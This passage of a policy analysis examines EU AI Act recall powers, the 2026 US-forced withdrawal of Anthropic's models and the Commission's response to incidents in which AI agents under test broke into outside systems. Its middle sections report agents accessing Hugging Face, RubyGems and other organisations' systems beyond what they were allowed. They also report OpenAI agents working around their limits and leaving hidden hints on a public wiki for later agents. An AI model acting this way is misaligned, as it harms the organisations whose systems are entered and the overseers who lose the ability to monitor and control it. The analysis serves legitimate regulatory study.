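| Ground | A licence requirement under export law | Usually a risk and a breach of the AI Act | "Necessary and appropriate" |
| Time for the company to respond | Hours | Ten working days, unless the case is urgent | Ten working days, unless the case is urgent |
| Reasons | No specific details in the letter | Exact grounds | Exact grounds |
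| Return | Negotiated in private | The company corrects the fault | No set criteria; the Commission may accept binding commitments |
| Challenge | Narrow grounds in the federal courts | National courts | EU courts, without automatic suspension |

If the Commission had given Anthropic the ordinary ten working days from 12 June, the company's answer would have been due on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 began to return. The Commission could have moved much faster in an urgent case, and a regulator who believed Sacks's account would have called this case urgent. Even then, the company would have received written reasons that it could show to a judge.

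A bypass that has hurt nobody is not a serious incident under the Act, so it would not by itself have triggered the incident-reporting deadlines. The request would also have applied only to the EU market, so Fable 5 could have stayed online elsewhere. Anthropic would have had to sort users by location, which is much easier than sorting them by nationality.

The EU has little advantage over the United States on the conditions for a model's return. Article 93 does not require the Commission to specify what would end a restriction, so a provider could end up in much the same private negotiation as Anthropic did.

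### What the withdrawal cost

Customers that had another model available adapted quickly. Notion, which makes software for notes and office work, disabled Fable 5 on 12 June and moved its customers' automated agents to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8, according to IsDown's *Outage in Notion* (2026). Legion, by contrast, claimed in court that every day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive, according to TechSpot, though this is a litigant's description of its own losses.

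The most quoted estimate of the wider cost was $12 million an hour, from Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Traders Union's *Garry Tan* sets out his calculation, which assumes that five million programmers, each costing $90 an hour, use leading AI models, and that Fable 5 does 17.8% of the work and makes that work about 15% more productive. The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that all five million were working at the same time and lost the whole 15%, although most of them could have switched to another strong model.

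*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) tests that assumption by treating the suspension as a natural experiment. It counts pull requests (sets of changes that programmers submit to a project) made with Anthropic's coding tool. It compares people who lost and regained Fable 5 with people who used Opus 4.8 throughout, so that anything affecting both groups on a given day cancels out. Fable 5 had scored 80.0% on a standard coding test, compared with 69.2% for Opus 4.8, but it did not lead to more finished work.

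This is the best evidence that losing Fable 5 did little harm to ordinary programmers. It is a limited measure of the harm from a recall, because users had had the model for only three days and few could have reorganised their work around it. Counting pull requests also misses differences in their quality and the security work for which Mythos 5 was most valuable.

The longer-lasting harm is probably the knowledge that it could happen again. Anthropic warned investors in its share-sale prospectus of similar government actions and of harm to its reputation, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The forecasting company FutureSearch cut its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value to about $627 billion during the ban, then restored only part of the cut afterwards, to about $720 billion, because the precedent remained. *Sovereign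 by necessity?* (2026) draws a similar conclusion for foreign governments, that Washington can withdraw a hosted model at any time without notice.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023

Economists have studied an earlier sudden withdrawal in more detail. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced that it had temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. It cited a data leak that month, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data, and the absence of age checks. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy. Like Anthropic three years later, OpenAI withdrew the product because it could not otherwise comply with a narrower order.

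The Italian authority handled the return much better. In April it published a list of the changes it wanted, with dates, including a clearer privacy notice and a way for people to object to the use of their data. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, and anyone could check the company's changes against the list.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured the effect on programmers in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, in Italy and other European countries before and after the announcement. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, although the block lasted four weeks. Searches for tools that get around internet blocks rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The economists concluded that people quickly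 regained access to ChatGPT but lost time finding a way to do so.

The size of that drop is doubtful. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same economists, used daily data on more than 36,000 users and found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. Both papers are consistent with a brief disruption, but the later one is not consistent with a general halving of output. Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in Italian companies more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse than shares in less exposed ones during the ban. That is a large loss for a four-week interruption, so investors may also have been pricing in the risk of further restrictions.

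Workarounds matter more for an EU recall than for the American order, because Anthropic switched the models off worldwide and users could not regain access by disguising their location. If the Commission had a hosted model withdrawn only in the EU, hospitals using the faulty triage software would comply, because they have no reason to disguise their location to keep using a defective product. People who wanted a model for hacking would have a strong reason to disguise theirs. A regional recall would therefore work much better against a defect than against misuse.

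## How the Commission has used its discretion since August 2026

The European Commission learned in July that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. By 6 December it had sent the two companies involved two rounds of questions but had not restricted any model. By contrast, over a bypass that had hurt nobody, the US government forced Fable 5 offline within a day of first warning Anthropic.

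### What happened during the tests

The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July, is the best known of several. On 30 July Anthropic announced that three versions of Claude had gained access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 tests. Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice* reports Anthropic's account that a misunderstanding with Irregular, its testing partner, gave the models internet access and that none of them had tried to escape.

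Outsiders uncovered two more OpenAI cases. Between 11 May and 2 July, 3,103 agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems made 14,666 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, according to the researchers' count in ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The agents stored results there and left hints for later agents. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, weeks after its leadership had found out. On 11 September researchers described the second case, a May attack on RubyGems, which distributes packages for the Ruby programming language. A week later Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a test, according to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026).

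Whether these models were on the market matters for a recall. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI had never released, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports. Anthropic's three models included Mythos 5, which selected partners were using, though the tests may have taken place before its release in June.

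### From briefings to formal questions

Both companies told the Commission about the July disclosures before making them public. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's powers began, an official said the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally", according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but on 26 August *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) was already describing requests to more than 30 companies, so at least some went out earlier. In one set, the Office asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of a model by people or other AI systems, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release.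 The other set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the summaries the Act requires.

It is unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic received requests in August. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them. By early October, Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026) counted both companies among the recipients. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the two companies had handed over documents voluntarily, the AI Office judged these insufficient, and by mid-October it had sent formal requests. This account is consistent with both of the other reports.

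On 7 September, the Commission's digital spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki. He would not say when, which matters because the Act requires a report "without undue delay" and the agents' activity had ended in early July. On 11 September he told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly raised recall in connection with particular incidents before. The RubyGems findings came out the same day, and the Commission later admitted that OpenAI had never reported that incident.

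On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

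On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) described the same position on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

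### Whether the Act covers a model under test

Article 2(8) exempts "research, testing or development activity" on AI systems and models before anyone places them on the market or puts them into service. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, which does not seem to describe an agent breaking into a company's servers. On this reading, what OpenAI's research model did to Hugging Face falls under computer-crime, data-protection and liability law, and the AI Act does not apply.

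Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act is "product legislation". Four members of the European Parliament take the narrow view and complain about it. They include Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, and they argue that the gap leaves Europeans "unprotected", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

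The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape doesn't fit the Act's definition of such testing well. The Act defines it as a temporary trial of a *system*, for its intended purpose, to gather data on whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

The Commission has defended a wider reach with two arguments that are not quite compatible. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that one of its officials accepted that the rules do not apply during testing. The official argued that they start to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and believed this had happened with Hugging Face. Regnier has made a similar statement. Yet the Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run,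 the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. If that is right, a developer with careless test arrangements breaks the law even before a model leaves the test environment.

The text of the Act better supports the lifecycle argument. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use, which would be odd if the legislators had meant to exempt development entirely. Lawyers on the other side can answer that the article applies only to those who place a model on the market, and that it covers risks built into that model during development. The argument about escape is easier to explain to the public, but nothing in the Act treats an escape as placing a model on the market.

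The Commission may have a less ambitious argument for covering OpenAI's research model. Under its guidelines from July 2025, everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run counts as the same model, before and after release. If the research model shared its pre-training with a model already on sale in the EU, the Commission could treat the two as one. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and OpenAI would presumably contest this, but the AI Office can ask whether the two models shared pre-training.

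The readings give different results for the summer's cases. The last column assumes the model is capable enough to count as one with systemic risk.

| | Only released models are covered | Covered after an escape that affects the EU | Covered from pre-training onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Not covered, at least for the research model | Covered, in the Commission official's view | Covered |
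| DseWiki | Covered only if the agents ran on a released model | Probably covered, since the site is European | Covered |
| Anthropic's three cases | Covered only for models already released at the time | Depends on where the three organisations are and what happened there | Covered |
| Careless testing with no escape | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

An effect on the EU may also be harder to prove than the official suggested. Hugging Face is an American company with French founders and a Paris office. In November, the Commission was still asking which incidents had affected Europe.

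### What a recall could do here

Of the measures on supply in Article 93, only a restriction could affect a model that nobody outside the company uses, because there are no customers or sales for a withdrawal or recall to stop. The Commission could ask OpenAI not to release the research model, or anything built from it, in the EU until the model had passed agreed tests. Interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, are best suited to unreleased models, but they require an apparent infringement, which again raises the dispute over the exemption.

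None of this would stop OpenAI from running the model in California. A change in how companies test would be more useful, and the Commission could request one as risk mitigation if an evaluation gave it grounds. Harshvardhan Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, suggests that regulators could require restrictions on internet access until a company has dealt with the safety problem. He also warns that companies can answer a market restriction by saying they have shut down one model and are using another.

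Anthropic's case is different, because the Commission could have recalled Mythos 5 from the partners that had it. But if Anthropic's account is right, the fault lay in the arrangement with its testing partner. Cutting off European customers would not have changed that arrangement, and a court would probably have found the measure disproportionate. The OpenAI incidents are more worrying for ordinary users, because OpenAI's agents worked around the limits placed on them, and a related model on sale might do the same for a customer. The Commission could find out by evaluating the released models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing them, but the Commission has not announced an evaluation of its own under the Act.

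### Why it has taken this long

Virkkunen's explanation is that the Commission does not know enough. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, she told Portuguese journalists on 9 November that companies' reports did not give a full picture, that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Two incidents support her account. The company did not report the RubyGems incident. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, found the agents on DseWiki, and a reporting duty does little when the provider has not noticed the incident.

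The Commission had heard about the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's three cases by the end of July, and it gained the power to demand information on 2 August. It seems to have sent formal questions about the incidents only in October, after first seeking documents voluntarily. It therefore waited at least eight weeks to use even the mildest of its powers. Missing facts are a weak justification for that delay, because they were a reason to ask questions sooner.

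Staffing explains part of the delay. In late July the AI Office had 145 people in six teams, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, according to Soares. By October The New Indian Express put the total at about 125. The 38 extra posts the Commission has proposed still depend on next year's budget. A lack of expertise is harder to establish. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen told Parliament earlier in the year that the safety unit had more than 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Four outside researchers were enough to document the takeover of DseWiki, which was in public view. A small team could draft questions about known incidents, though checking the answers might take a larger one.

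The Commission's critics find pressure from Washington the easiest explanation to believe, and one EU official has given it some support. The official, speaking anonymously, admitted in an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. President Trump had threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU's July fine on Google, according to The Next Web. US export controls on Mythos certainly slowed Europe down, delaying European testing by months.

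However, the Commission did fine Google, even though it could expect this to anger Trump. The plan to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic surfaced a month after Trump's party lost both houses of Congress, a result that the EU hoped would make an international agreement on AI easier. But the companies' replies had arrived only ten days before the plan was reported, which is enough to explain the timing without the election. Political caution probably has more effect on how far the Commission will go than on whether it asks questions.

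The public argument has given too little weight to the legal risk. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents all took place before 2 August, when the Commission's power to fine began. The duties had applied for a year by then, but a company could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct that carried no fine at the time. The Commission would have a stronger case over later conduct, such as a missing report or a failure to improve precautions. Because the testing exemption is also disputed, the Commission could lose its first formal case against a model provider on two separate points before a court reached the facts. A careful lawyer would want the companies' written answers before opening one.

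This caution also has drawbacks. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Axel Voss, a German conservative and ally of Commission President von der Leyen, complained that the Commission's working methods do not suit such a fast-changing technology and that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. Later, the Future Society and other groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if needed, removal from the market and fines. They also want the AI Office to be able to check companies' claims, since the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. This second demand is more practical, because after the RubyGems omission the Commission has little reason to treat a provider's list of incidents as complete.

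The Commission replies that the system is working. A spokesperson said in September that it had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, and Regnier calls the rules "fully fit for purpose" because they have already made companies give information to regulators. Virkkunen says the Commission always starts with information requests and can then open investigations, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. The Commission does work this way in other fields, but that does not explain why a spokesman raised the possibility of recall in September, about a month before the Commission formally asked OpenAI and Anthropic what had happened.

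### Whether a duty would have changed anything

The Commission has used its discretion only at the lowest level. It has made no public move towards an evaluation, a binding commitment, an Article 93 request or a fine. Four months is a short time in EU enforcement, where the Google shopping case took seven years. Proceedings opened in December or January would fall within the three to six months that Touzet of SaferAI thought would set the tone. If the Commission opens none by February, the sceptics' case will be much stronger.

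The summer's incidents are also a poor test of whether the Commission would recall a model when it ought to. A better test would be a case like the faulty triage model, where the model is on sale and doing harm every day and the provider refuses to fix it. In the summer's incidents, the harm had mostly ended before the Commission could act, and at least one of the main models was not for sale. The Commission's restraint over a recall is therefore not evidence either way of what it would do in the triage case.

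For the same reasons, a binding duty to recall would have had almost no effect. The testing exemption would limit that duty as much as it limits the power to recall. A duty triggered by a serious incident might not have applied to DseWiki, because the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable damage.

A duty to respond could have changed at least the timing of the AI Office's response. If the seven-day rule for high-risk systems had applied to the Office, it would have had to act on OpenAI's wiki report by 14 September at the latest, and a formal demand for information might have been enough to comply. That would have brought the questions forward by at least a couple of weeks. The rule would have made no difference to RubyGems, which OpenAI did not report.

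Perez's milder proposal, a reasoned decision within a set period, would have achieved more. The Commission would have had to state in writing whether it thought the Act covered OpenAI's research model, and why. Companies and members of the European Parliament are still arguing over spokesmen's remarks on that point. OpenAI could have challenged a written decision that imposed anything on it. If the Commission had decided that the Act did not apply, legislators would have known which gap to close while developers were already testing their next models.
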